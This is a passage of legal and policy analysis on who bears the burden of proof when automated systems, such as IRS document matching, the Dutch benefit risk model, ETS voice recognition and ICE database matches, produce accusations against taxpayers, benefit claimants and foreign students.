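Suppose the tax authority, rather than the benefit agency, notices that the café worker's records do not match, concludes that she under-reported her wages, and bills her for more tax. The employer's form and the missing payslips are the same as before, but now she usually has to prove the government wrong. In the United States, courts presume that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has calculated a person's tax correctly unless the taxpayer produces evidence that it has not.

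### Why the taxpayer has to disprove the figure

American judges developed this rule without a statute. Morris (1999) collects the reasons for it in *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 3*. The most important is that the taxpayer usually controls the evidence. She knows who paid her and can keep the receipts, while the IRS knows mainly what she and the people who pay her report. Another is that someone who ignores a tax demand should not end up better off than someone who pays it and sues for a refund. The rule also makes tax collection more efficient, because the government does not have to prove each person's income from scratch.

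Tax also differs from benefits because a tax return is the taxpayer's own account of her income, and often no official has examined it before the IRS questions it. The argument that succeeded in *McCarthy*, that the agency wants to undo its own earlier decision, is therefore weaker in tax cases.

The strength of the argument from records depends on the fact in dispute. A painter can keep receipts to prove what he spent on paint, but he would have no receipt to prove that he never received a payment.

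### The presumption and its limits

The usual authority for the presumption is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Welch v. Helvering* (1933). Welch had been secretary of a grain company that went bankrupt. To win back its customers for his new business, he repaid about $47,000 of its debts over five years and deducted the payments as ordinary business expenses. The Commissioner, who heads the IRS, refused the deduction. Justice Cardozo wrote that this ruling had "the support of a presumption of correctness" and that Welch had to prove it wrong. The parties agreed on what Welch had paid and disputed only how to classify it, so the case offers little guidance on what should happen when the government's facts are doubtful.

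Two years later, *Helvering v. Taylor* (1935) concerned a dispute over facts. Taylor bought the stock of four utilities for $96,030 and exchanged it for preferred and common shares in a new holding company, which later paid him $99,000 for the preferred shares. To tax his profit, the Commissioner had to know how much of the $96,030 counted as the cost of the preferred shares. Taylor said all of it did, which left a profit of $2,970. The Commissioner divided the 1927 cost in proportion to 1928 prices, arrived at a profit of about $50,229, and demanded another $9,157 in tax. Like Centrelink's averaging, this formula filled in a missing fact by assuming that one period resembled another.

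By the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, a lower court had found the division wrong, but nobody had established the right one. The Commissioner argued that Taylor therefore still had to pay the amount assessed. The majority held that a taxpayer who shows that an assessment is arbitrary and excessive does not also have to prove the correct figure, and sent the case back for more evidence. The rule is harsher for someone who has already paid and sues for a refund, because she must prove exactly how much the government owes her.

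*United States v. Janis* (1976) denied the presumption of correctness to assessments without any foundation. State officials had seized betting records and cash from Janis, and the IRS used the records to assess gambling taxes. A state court then held the search warrant invalid. *Judicial Integrity Rationale for the Exclusionary Rule Rejected*, a law review comment, recounts that the justices still allowed the IRS to use the records. This assessment therefore had a foundation, but the justices recognised a "narrow but important category" of "naked" assessments that do not.

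The Fifth Circuit's *Portillo v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1991) applied the exception to a computer match. Ramon Portillo, a painting subcontractor in El Paso, reported $10,800 from a contractor named Navarro for 1984. Navarro later filed a Form 1099, on which businesses report payments to contractors, for $35,305. Portillo admitted that he had missed $3,125, which brought his total to $13,925, the sum of the cheques Navarro could produce. Navarro claimed to have paid the other $21,380 in cash but had no records of it. Portillo's own ledger had been stolen from his truck.

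An IRS reviewer thought there were several ways to check whether Portillo had received the cash, and suggested starting with Navarro's tax return. The agent on the case replied that Portillo had the burden of proving he had not received the cash. The Tax Court, which hears disputes before the taxpayer has to pay, agreed with the agent.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that part of the decision. It accepted that the match was enough for a valid notice, but said the IRS had "arbitrarily decided to attribute veracity to Navarro" and had given the judges no reason to believe him. The IRS had to look for other support, such as bank deposits or cash spending, before relying on the presumption. When the case returned in 1993, the IRS's defenders pointed to Navarro's credibility as a witness. The court answered that one person's word could not support the notice, however credible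 he was.

Portillo lost on his expenses. He had relied on a paint shop to keep his invoices, and it had lost eighteen weeks of them. The judges upheld a negligence penalty and the denial of $7,462 in deductions, because the tax code required him to keep those records himself. I think the two results are consistent, because the court held him responsible for missing records he had a duty to keep, but not for being unable to document cash he denied receiving.

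### How Congress moved the burden

In 1996 Congress put a version of *Portillo* into section 6201(d) of the Internal Revenue Code. If a taxpayer reasonably disputes in court income that a third party reported to the IRS, and she has cooperated fully, the IRS must produce "reasonable and probative information" beyond the third party's form. Full cooperation includes giving the IRS timely access to the documents and witnesses she controls.

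*Lesson From The Tax Court* (Camp, 2023) describes how this worked for Tanisha Trice. The Social Security Administration reported that it had paid her $17,164 in disability benefits in 2017, and the IRS relied on that form. She disputed the figure and cooperated. The IRS then obtained her bank records, which showed deposits of $13,866. The records were enough evidence for that amount, but not for the remaining $3,298, which consisted of $487 in insurance premiums and $2,811 in "work adjustments". The judge thought the Social Security Administration might never have paid her the $2,811, since it may have reduced her benefit because she was working. He refused to decide either item for the IRS without a trial.

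Camp reads section 6201(d) as moving only the burden of production, though he is not certain. On that reading, once the IRS produces something beyond the form, the taxpayer still has to persuade the court.

Section 7491 of the U.S. Code, *Burden of proof*, which Congress added in 1998, can also shift the burden of persuasion to the IRS. The taxpayer must introduce credible evidence on a disputed fact, meaning evidence good enough to decide the point if the IRS offered nothing in reply. She must also have kept the required records and cooperated with reasonable requests. If she has done all this and the evidence is evenly balanced, she wins. Companies worth more than $7 million cannot use the rule.

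Morris thought the burden-shifting rule might not change tax trials much, because taxpayers must still keep the required records and cooperate with the IRS. In *Higbee*, an early case available in Tax Notes, the Tax Court ruled that a couple could not shift the burden for their disputed deductions because they had no credible evidence. The rule most helps taxpayers who kept the records the law required but still cannot settle the question.

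Two other parts of section 7491 do not depend on the taxpayer's evidence. Under the first, the IRS bears the burden of proof if it reconstructs a person's income solely from statistics about unrelated taxpayers. This part probably matters most for machine learning, because a model that estimated a waiter's tips from other waiters' returns would be doing just that. But because the rule is limited to cases that rely solely on such statistics, the IRS could add one fact about the waiter, such as his hours, and argue that the rule no longer applied. The second part gives the IRS the burden of production in court when it seeks a penalty from an individual.

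### A mismatch notice from start to finish

Suppose the café worker reports wages of $34,000. Her employer's form lists $44,000, because a bookkeeper credited her with $10,000 of a colleague's pay. At a tax rate of 12 percent, the extra $10,000 adds $1,200 in tax. The same mistake happened the year before, so the IRS program also proposes a negligence penalty of 20 percent, or $240. The bill is $1,440 plus interest.

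The IRS's Automated Underreporter program uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to compare the two figures and generate a letter called a CP2000. According to Camp, IRS computers treat the third party's form as correct, and the taxpayer has 30 days to explain why it is wrong. Camp once received such a letter after he and his sisters sold a house they had inherited from their grandmother. The title company had reported the whole price as a payment to him, though he had received a third of it, and in his view none of it was taxable. Section 6201(d) does not help the taxpayer at this stage because it applies only in court.

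If the café worker does not reply, the IRS can send a notice of deficiency, a formal demand that gives her 90 days to petition the Tax Court. If she misses that deadline, she can generally still pay the bill and sue for a refund, but she will have to prove the exact amount she is owed.

If she files in time, she can dispute the form by showing the judge bank statements with deposits that fit wages of $34,000. If she has also cooperated by giving the IRS what it asked for, the IRS must produce evidence beyond the form, such as the café's payroll records. Even if these repeat the bookkeeper's mistake, they probably meet the IRS's burden of production. Her bank statements may still be credible evidence under section 7491, in which case the IRS has to persuade the judge that she earned the extra $10,000, and she would owe nothing if the judge could not decide.

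A taxpayer is worse off if she never filed a return. In *Parker v. Commissioner* (1997), the Fifth Circuit held that the IRS need not investigate a third party's report that the taxpayer has not disputed. An undisputed report can still be wrong, but the IRS has less reason to check it.

### Penalties that nobody reviews

Since 1998, section 6751(b) of the tax code has required a supervisor to approve most penalties in writing, but it exempts those "automatically calculated through electronic means". That makes sense for a late-filing penalty, which depends on a date. The Tax Court has applied the exemption much more widely. In *Walquist* (2019), it exempted a 20 percent penalty for a large understatement of tax because software had determined the penalty "without the involvement of a human IRS examiner" (quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Review Not Required for Substantial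 Underpayment Penalty*). Parker Tax Publishing's *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)* (2023) reports that the court also exempted a penalty for intentionally disregarding the duty to file wage forms.

The Treasury Department's *Supervisory and higher level official approval for penalties*, a regulation in force since December 2024, makes the exemption depend on how the taxpayer responds. A penalty is automatic if a computer program generates the notice that proposes it. It stops being automatic if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the response. In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer responds to a CP2000 notice only by asking for more time and sends nothing else. The computer issues the notice of deficiency, and no supervisor has to approve the penalty.

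A person would therefore review the café worker's $240 penalty if she objected to it, but not if the letter went to an old address. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Require an Employee to Determine and a Supervisor to Approve All Negligence* (2024) objects to this result. The Advocate, who leads an independent office inside the IRS, points out that negligence depends on whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to comply. The program proposes the penalty when income reported to the IRS seems to be missing from a tax return for a second year in a row, but it cannot determine whether the employer's form went to the wrong address or contained an error. IRS lawyers have advised that the penalty is appropriate "in the absence of any other evidence", but the program does not check for other evidence.

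The IRS replies, in a response published by the National Taxpayer Advocate, that its procedures follow current law and sound tax administration. It is right about the law as the Tax Court has read it, but its claim of sound administration is harder to accept for negligence penalties, because human review of them appears affordable. In fiscal year 2023 the IRS imposed 38.2 million income tax penalties on individuals, estates and trusts, about 37.6 million of them for late payment, underpaid estimated tax, late filing or bad cheques. Negligence penalties are among the roughly 600,000 others, so reviewing each one would involve only a small share of the total. These counts do not show how many penalties were wrong.

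The Advocate wants Congress to end the exemption for negligence. The National Taxpayers Union's *Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act Advances Long Overdue Reforms* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would make clear that supervisors must approve penalties before the IRS sends the notices. That change would not help the café worker if her penalty remains exempt from approval.

People who want to answer a notice may also struggle to reach anyone at the IRS. CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* (2026) reports that the IRS received 48.1 million calls during the 2026 filing season and that its staff answered 21 percent of them, down from 25 percent a year earlier. Some of the other callers got automated answers, so not every call that staff didn't answer was a failure. Still, a person who cannot find out what the letter means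 effectively has less than 30 days to respond.

The IRS can assess tax immediately, without a notice of deficiency, when it finds what the code calls a mathematical or clerical error. These errors include some mismatched identity numbers as well as arithmetic mistakes. The taxpayer need only object within 60 days to make the IRS cancel the assessment and use the ordinary procedure. If she does not object in time, she loses the chance to go to the Tax Court before paying. The Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act, enacted in December 2025, requires math-error notices to identify the error, show the calculation and display the deadline prominently. The Act does not shift the burden, but it should help more taxpayers understand that they bear it.

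The IRS also uses machine learning to help choose returns for audit, but the presumption attaches only later, to the amount in the notice.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands the tax authority also pays childcare benefit, and it asked parents for the kind of proof it expected from taxpayers. The benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs, and the parents pay the rest. The authority paid in advance, based on an estimate, and settled the amount after the year ended. Parents then had to be able to show what they had spent.

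From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk that they were wrong. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but the model gave no reasons for its scores. For part of that time, one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority also investigated whole childminding agencies for fraud. In 2014 it stopped the benefits of several hundred families who used one agency, before establishing what each family had done. It then demanded contracts, invoices and proof of payment, often without telling parents which document was missing.

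A parent with a gap in those papers could lose the whole benefit. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 in a year, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and she had to pay €2,000. She can prove that the childminder received €11,500, but has no receipt for the last €500. The authority would have treated her as having no right to any benefit and made her repay all €10,000. If it had cut the benefit in proportion to the missing costs, she would have owed about €417.

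For years the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted that the legislation required this all-or-nothing result. A parent who proved almost everything on appeal could therefore still lose. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to many parents it labelled as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, which made the debts harder to bear.

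On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its position, although the legislation had not changed. It held that a parent who could prove only part of her costs could be entitled to a proportionate benefit, and that the authority had to weigh the effects on her before reclaiming the full amount. Parents still had to prove what they had paid, but a small gap in their proof no longer meant losing the whole benefit. How much a person loses by failing to prove a fact can therefore matter more than who has to prove it.

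The National Ombudsman had criticised the authority's treatment of the families in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept pressing for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. It later offered affected parents flat-rate compensation.

In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) groups the affair with MiDAS and Robodebt and blames a "fraud-first presumption" embedded in automated systems. The Dutch evidence supports this only partly. The model influenced whom officials examined, but officials and judges applied the rule that turned a missing receipt into a debt of €10,000. A perfectly accurate model would not have made that rule fair, though it would have subjected fewer honest parents to it.

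### When the dispute is about the agency's own system

The argument from record-keeping assumes that the disputed fact concerns the taxpayer's own affairs. Suppose instead that the café worker's employer reported her pay correctly, but the IRS program attached someone else's form to her file. Only the IRS would have a record of what the program did, however carefully she kept her own papers. If whoever controls the records should bear the risk of gaps in them, the IRS should bear that risk here. Otherwise it would gain from keeping poor logs, which would discourage record-keeping.

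Defenders of the presumption can fairly reply that she does not need to know how the program failed, because the Tax Court decides afresh how much tax she owes. She can prove her wages from her bank statements, and under *Taylor* she only has to show that the IRS's figure is arbitrary and excessive. This is why courts generally refuse to examine the "administrative policy or procedure" behind a notice, a rule the Fifth Circuit repeated in 2020. If she did earn the money, a fault in the matching program is no reason to excuse her from the tax.

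This works when she has another way to prove her income, but it works badly if the bank statements are gone or she has to prove that nobody paid her in cash. The match may then be the main evidence against her, and the case would depend on whether it is reliable. Recalculating her wages also doesn't settle a negligence penalty, which depends on whether there was an innocent explanation. Only the IRS can show what its program checked before proposing the penalty.

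The need for revenue is a better argument for keeping some presumption. If every $1,200 claim required the IRS to prove from scratch that its whole system worked, the agency would abandon many valid claims. But much of that evidence would be the same in every case, so the IRS could test the system once and use the results thousands of times, while each taxpayer would have to pay for her own expert.

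The present rules do little to make the IRS run that test. Camp points out that even after *Portillo*, IRS computers treat third-party forms as correct by default. The IRS has to find more evidence when a taxpayer disputes the form, cooperates and reaches court. But if the same fault produced letters to 10,000 other people, each of them still has 30 days to explain why the computer is wrong.

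## Immigration: who must prove status, eligibility and fraud

Suppose the café worker is a foreign student in the United States, and a database search links her to an old arrest. Officials could use that result to refuse her a visa, end her student status or try to deport her. The burden of proof differs among these decisions.

Section 1361 of Title 8 of the US Code requires a visa applicant to prove that she is eligible, so an officer who is left in doubt refuses the visa. Once she has been lawfully admitted, the government has to prove that it can deport her. In *Woodby v. INS* (1966), the US Supreme Court required "clear, unequivocal, and convincing evidence" because deportation can sever every tie a person has formed in the country. In Britain, the person appealing an immigration decision generally bears the burden, but the Home Office, the interior ministry, must prove an allegation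 of dishonesty, as the Upper Tribunal explained in *DK and RK* (2022).

Access to review also varies. A student facing deportation usually gets a hearing before an immigration judge, but someone refused a visa by a consulate can rarely challenge the refusal in court. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), an American citizen challenged the refusal of her husband's visa. Officials had refused it partly because they suspected that he belonged to a gang, which he denied. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to have her husband admitted, so the courts would not examine the refusal.

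A machine error is hardest to correct at the visa stage. The applicant loses if the officer is unsure, she may never learn of the database match, and a judge will seldom ask whether the match was correct. Few cases reach court, so nobody is likely to notice a pattern of errors. A search that confused people with the same common surname could cause refusals for years.

### Voice recognition and the English tests

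From 2011 many foreign students in Britain had to pass an approved English test to get or extend a visa. In February 2014 the BBC broadcast undercover footage of staff at test centres letting impostors sit one of these tests, the TOEIC, and reading out the answers to multiple-choice questions. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that produces the test, then used voice recognition software to search its recordings for the same voice under different candidates' names.

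The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that the software flagged 58,464 of the 66,471 tests taken worldwide, or 88 percent. Two people then listened to each flagged test. They confirmed 33,735 and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729. The Upper Tribunal later cited a higher confirmation rate, over 80 percent, from one stage of the process. At either rate, acting on the software alone would have meant accusing thousands of people whose cheating the listeners had not confirmed.

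ETS classified 33,663 UK tests (58 percent) as "invalid", meaning it saw clear evidence of cheating. It classified another 22,476 (39 percent) as "questionable", often because the centre had produced many invalid results, and accepted only 2,222. The Home Office revoked the visas of people with invalid results when it could identify them. People with questionable results kept their visas but had to take a new test and attend an interview to extend them. The software sorted the recordings and officials made the decisions, but the officials could not check ETS's work, so its label largely determined whom they accused of fraud.

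For two years the Home Office revoked visas without an independent expert's view of the method. In 2015 an expert commissioned by the National Union of Students said the software might have erred in up to 20 percent of cases and the listeners in up to 30 percent. The Home Office's expert estimated in 2016 that far fewer than 1 percent of the people ETS identified as cheats were innocent. He started from a 2 percent error rate in a pilot on a different ETS test and reasoned that the listeners' checks would have reduced it. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate its listeners were. ETS had run no pilot for the TOEIC and had no control group, so nobody had validated the system on that test.

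The National Audit Office looked for results that the known methods of cheating could not easily explain. About 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored below the level required for study in the UK, which would be odd if they had paid someone else to take the test. ETS's data also wrongly listed about 6,000 people as UK nationals, and the Home Office did not know why. The National Audit Office still found it reasonable to conclude that cheating had been widespread, because the distribution of marks was unusual and courts had convicted people who ran centres with many invalid tests. It could not say how many of the accused were innocent.

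By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, including about 2,500 who were forcibly removed, though some may have left for unrelated reasons. Parliament had removed the ordinary right of appeal for many students, so they had to bring human rights claims instead. Others could appeal only from abroad until December 2017, when the courts ruled that such appeals did not protect them adequately.

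Tribunals nevertheless heard about 12,500 appeals from people with invalid or questionable certificates. Of the appeals that one side won, the appellants won about 40 percent, many for reasons other than the cheating allegation, such as having a British child. The Home Office analysed only its first 385 defeats, up to September 2016. In 17 percent of them the person had proved their innocence, and in 57 percent the Home Office had failed to prove cheating. Many people in the second group would probably have lost if they had borne the burden of persuasion.

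### From accusation to proof

The Court of Appeal's *Amanat Hussain Chowdhury v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) sets out the current law in three stages. First, the Home Office must produce enough evidence of deception to call for an answer. The student must then offer an innocent explanation with a minimum level of plausibility. If she does, the Home Office must persuade the tribunal that the explanation is more likely than not false.

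British judges call the burden of production an "evidential burden" and the burden of persuasion a "legal burden". The Home Office bears the burden of persuasion on dishonesty throughout, even when its evidence is strong enough that a student who says nothing will lose. *DK and RK* rejected the view in some earlier decisions that the burden of proof moves back and forth between the parties.

Two Upper Tribunal rulings reached opposite results under this rule. In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Home Office relied on general evidence about ETS's process and evidence about the two students. This was barely enough to require an answer from the students. The tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the general evidence, heard the students, and held that the Home Office had not proved they were dishonest.

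By the time of *DK and RK*, the Home Office had more evidence, including the expert estimates and the records of criminal trials. At one centre, a spreadsheet listed a second name in brackets beside the candidate's in 145 of 795 tests, which the trial judge took as strong evidence of an impostor. At another centre, ETS had cancelled every result. The Upper Tribunal accepted that voice recognition might wrongly identify 1 percent of cases, or possibly 3 percent, and found the evidence "amply sufficient" to prove fraud unless something credible contradicted it.

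The tribunal disbelieved both appellants' accounts. DK said that he had asked for a test centre near his home in south-east London, but he had gone to Watford, on the other side of the city. He remembered ten or twelve people at a session where the records showed 27, of whom 20 had used an impostor. RK's first speaking score was too low for her visa. Someone took a second test in her name and sent the Home Office the better result, but she said she knew nothing about it.

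An error rate of 1 to 3 percent would mean roughly 340 to 1,000 false flags among the 33,663 invalid UK tests. Each wrongly flagged candidate would face evidence that was at least 97 percent likely to be right, under a standard of proof of "more likely than not". A candidate who could offer only a denial would nearly always lose, even though the Home Office formally bore the burden of proof.

The best safeguard is the recording. If a candidate obtains it and the voice is hers, she can show that the match was wrong. DK and RK had both obtained their recordings, and neither claimed to be the speaker.

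A candidate who hears a stranger's voice on the recording has a harder task, because she must argue that someone attached the wrong recording to her name. She has no records of how the centre or ETS handled the files, and the audio files no longer carry their original time, date and location stamps. The tribunal thought a mix-up very unlikely, because a centre that sold false results would take care to credit them to its customers, and nobody else had a motive to swap recordings.

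That reasoning is persuasive for most candidates, but the tribunal had quoted trial evidence about a woman to whom it does not easily apply. Bernita Basnet, who spoke good English, went to a centre in 2013 after paying her solicitor a substantial fee. A stranger sat down beside her and insisted on taking the test for her, despite her protests. A voice match from that session could be accurate and still be misleading about what Basnet had agreed to.

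The tribunal also risked counting the same evidence twice when it treated fraud at a centre as context that made an individual accusation more plausible. The National Audit Office found that ETS had changed some classifications to fit the pattern at the centre after the listeners had finished. The Home Office could not say how many, though ETS's lists contained 462 more invalid tests than the listeners had confirmed. If ETS marked a test invalid because of where the candidate sat it, the centre's record is not further evidence against that candidate.

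*DK and RK* now affects almost every later case. The Court of Appeal held in 2022 that another tribunal would need good reason to depart from the findings in that case, which would "inevitably mean substantial fresh evidence". The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions* quote the finding that voice recognition was "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable". In *Chowdhury*, a first-tier judge had believed a student partly because he had asked for his recording, which the judge thought an innocent person would do. The Court of Appeal agreed that the case had to be heard again because the judge had said that the burden moved between the parties and had not engaged with *DK and RK*.

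One thorough examination of a system can save thousands of small hearings, but the government is a party to every case, while a student is normally a party to only one. After *SM and Qadir*, the Home Office could improve its evidence and try again. A student who wants to reopen *DK and RK* has to find substantial new evidence about a process that ETS ran and even the Home Office could not inspect. If one ruling is to settle whether a system is reliable, the agency should have to validate the system first, and newly discovered errors should reopen the ruling as easily as the government's improved evidence did.

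### The student records of spring 2025

The American terminations began with ordinary data matching. In March 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) started running the names of just under 1.3 million foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, a federal police database. An official, Andre Watson, described the operation at an April hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Between 10 and 20 employees, helped by contractors, spent two or three weeks on it. They got over 16,000 hits and kept about 6,400 after comparing the two sets of records. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide by the American Institute of Physics, reports that the discarded hits were false matches, so about 60 percent of the original hits were wrong.

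Even a correct match was weak evidence that a student had failed to maintain status. Under the regulations, a criminal record counts as such a failure if it is a conviction for a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year, but the database includes missing persons, people who were arrested but never charged, and people whose charges were dismissed.

ICE sent the 6,400 names to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 visas. The department told ICE to terminate those students' records in SEVIS, the government's database of foreign students, along with the records of others whose visas had already expired. An expired visa does not by itself make a student's stay unlawful, because a visa is only for entering the country. Watson testified that his staff had reviewed the matches case by case. But Mshale's *The US government has a new policy* (2025) reports that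 an official who received a spreadsheet of 734 names replied within 24 hours, "Please terminate all in SEVIS." People made the decisions after the software found the matches, though it is hard to see how anyone could have weighed 734 cases in a day. AIP found it unclear whether the review had spared any students.

Nobody asked the students for an explanation before ICE terminated their records. A lawyer who represented about 125 of them told the court that none had received notice. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate in Texas, learned from her university that ICE had terminated her record. Police had arrested her for shoplifting in 2023, and the charge was dropped after she took a course and did community service. The spreadsheet ICE used had "DISMISSED" beside her name. The government also admitted that it had not known the outcome of Manoj Mashatti's drink-driving charge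 when it made the match. That charge had also been dismissed, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026).

Students sued across the country. On 25 April 2025, after the government had lost dozens of rulings, the Justice Department said that ICE would restore the records, according to Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025). ICE eventually reinstated every record it had terminated under the initiative, including those of students who had not sued. Reversing course within weeks, as ICE did, is unusual among the systems described so far. Centrelink, for example, kept using averaging for years after tribunals began rejecting it. Emergency court orders probably made the difference, because each one stopped the harm at once and they arrived faster than the government could settle individual cases.

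The government then argued that the restored records left the courts nothing to decide, much as Centrelink's lawyers had in Madeleine Masterton's case. American law puts a heavy burden on a defendant who makes this argument. The defendant must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to happen again and that its effects are gone, so an agency cannot avoid a judgment just by correcting the files of people who sue. In *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, decided in March 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that ICE had shown neither. ICE's new policy let it terminate a record on "evidence" of a violation without explaining how it would assess that evidence.

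The government also argued that the students should have relied on the Privacy Act, which lets people seek corrections to federal records. But the Act does not cover Indian nationals such as Bushireddy, so accepting this argument would have left her with no remedy. Sooknanan rejected it and found the termination arbitrary, because nothing in ICE's file connected a dismissed charge with a failure to maintain status. Judges reached the same result for Mashatti in July 2026 and, as Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports, for a researcher in South Dakota. In these cases ICE had matched the right people but had no evidence of what the law required, so the courts did not have to decide a close question of fact.

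### Restored records, revoked visas

The State Department apparently did not restore the visas. Students like Bushireddy could stay and study, but if they went home to see a sick parent, they would need a new visa to return. The government's lawyer told the court that the government was not preventing Bushireddy from going home, since she could apply for another visa.

That answer leaves out the change in the burden of proof. While she was in the country with a valid status, the government needed a lawful ground to end that status. At a consulate she would have to prove her eligibility again, and she probably could not challenge a refusal in court. The use of a database match would have moved the burden from the government to her, even after a judge had ruled that use unlawful.

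Whether courts can review the revocations themselves is unsettled. Sooknanan described them as unreviewable by any court. Two days later, a federal judge in Boston, Patti Saris, let a university group's challenge to the mass revocations proceed and said that courts could review the administration's actions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026). If that view prevails, a faulty search that affects thousands of visas will be easier to challenge than a single consular refusal.

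### Tools that sort applications

Other software helps officials manage visa applications without recommending an accusation. The Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated applications red, amber or green for risk, partly by nationality. Officers made the final decisions but gave red applications more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, argued in a lawsuit that the tool was discriminatory and that past refusals helped to justify future red ratings. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court ruled.

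Suppose officers look for problems in every red application but in few green ones. Even if both groups of applicants make mistakes equally often, officers will find more mistakes in the red group and refuse more of those applicants. The refusals then seem to confirm the rating. Every applicant formally has the same burden of proof, but a red applicant has to remove more doubts to meet it.

Applicants for Canadian visas have challenged Chinook, software that gathers information from their applications into a spreadsheet so that officers can process them faster. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), the Federal Court rejected a complaint that artificial intelligence had decided a work permit application, because the evidence showed that an officer had. That finding does not show how far the software's layout shaped what the officer read, and an applicant who sees only a short refusal letter has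 little chance of proving that the layout affected the decision.

Officials could use a facial-recognition match as direct evidence of who someone is. Suppose an officer's app matches a woman's face to the record of a foreigner who has overstayed a visa. At a deportation hearing, the government must first prove that she is not a citizen, and the match is only evidence on that point. But if the officer treats the match as conclusive, she has to prove her citizenship on the street, perhaps without a passport.

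### What an applicant should have to prove

There are good reasons to keep the burden of proof for ordinary visas on the applicant. A state may choose which foreigners to admit, and most applicants have no right to enter. Many of the relevant facts are also abroad. A consular officer cannot easily find out whether a student's parents can pay her fees or whether she has a job to return to, but the student can send bank statements and a letter from an employer. If the officer had to disprove every claim, the government would have to investigate millions of people in other countries or admit applicants it knew little about.

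Neither reason fits an allegation of fraud well. A state's freedom to choose its immigrants does not make its accusations more likely to be true. British law makes the Home Office prove dishonesty, but the Upper Tribunal has treated an applicant's own knowledge as a reason to make him prove a reasonable excuse for failing to disclose his convictions. The English tests show why the Home Office should have to prove cheating, even if only the student knows whether she cheated. An honest candidate can describe the journey and the room, but ETS had the recordings and the records that linked them to names.

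Taking away an existing status is more like ending a benefit than refusing a first visa. Bushireddy had spent years and hundreds of thousands of dollars relying on the government's decision to admit her. The facts in dispute were in American police records. ICE could have read the word beside her name more easily than she could have guessed which record caused the termination.

The same distinction applies within a single visa application. The applicant can fairly bear the burden of proving her funds, plans and qualifications. But if the officer intends to refuse her because a database search produced an arrest or a voice match suggested cheating, the government has introduced a new fact from its own systems. It should have to produce the underlying record and show that the record is about her and matters under the law, rather than leave her to disprove an accusation she has not seen. She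 would still have to prove that she qualifies for the visa.

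## Whether a machine's output may be presumed correct

An agency required to produce the record behind an accusation may still try to avoid proving that the record is correct. It could invoke the American presumption of regularity or the English presumption that a computer worked correctly. Unlike the tax presumption, which protects the amount on a bill, these presumptions concern the people and machines that produced it.

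### What courts presume about officials

The leading case on the presumption of regularity is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). During and after the First World War, the US government seized thousands of German patents and sold them cheaply to a private foundation. A later administration sued to undo the sale, arguing among other things that Frank Polk, the State Department official who authorised it, had not known the relevant facts. The justices presumed that he had, because courts assume that officials have done their duties properly unless there is "clear evidence to the contrary".

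The presumption mostly covers steps that nobody outside the office sees. Courts presume that an official considered the file before signing, that a prosecutor chose a defendant for proper reasons, and that a clerk posted a letter. In *Butler v. Principi* (2001), a federal appeals court presumed that the veterans' department had sent a man notice of his appeal rights, although he said it had not. Clear evidence, such as an email showing that nobody opened the file, would rebut the presumption. Judges must examine the decision even if nothing rebuts the presumption. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a highway through a Memphis park, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the presumption did not spare an official "a thorough, probing, in-depth review".

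Several judges questioned the presumption in 2025 and 2026 because they no longer trusted federal officials to be candid or to obey orders. In August 2025, in a case about teachers' unions at military schools, Judge Paul Friedman wrote that the President might have forfeited the presumption in just six months. In January 2026 Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota listed nearly a hundred court orders that he said immigration officials had violated that month. Courts extend the presumption because officials usually deserve it, so a record like that weakens the case for it. But misconduct in one agency is weak evidence about a benefits office elsewhere.

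An honest official may know nothing about how a program works. If an officer copies the café worker's $3,000 debt from a screen into a letter and signs it, the presumption supports a finding that the officer copied the figure correctly, had authority to sign and posted the letter. It does not help show that the program compared the right records or that its formula fitted the statute. The officer who handled Deanna Amato's file followed the script, but the debt was false.

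In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), a Guantánamo case, the government relied on an intelligence report of an interview with Adnan Latif, who said that it misreported him. Two of the three appeal judges applied the presumption of regularity to the report. In their view, a court should presume that the official accurately recorded what the speaker said, but not that the speaker's statement was true. By the same reasoning, a court could presume that an officer accurately reported a program's output without presuming that the output was right. Judge Tatel dissented and would not have presumed even that the report was accurately recorded. He thought that courts had applied the presumption to transparent and familiar processes, whereas they knew almost nothing about how this report was produced. Courts also know almost nothing about how most government software produces its output.

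An agency that has tested its software can produce the results, so presuming that the tests took place would help only agencies that never ran them. This weakens the argument an agency could make that courts should presume its officials chose, tested and monitored the software properly. Educational Testing Service had never piloted its voice recognition on the TOEIC, and a presumption of proper testing would have hidden that.

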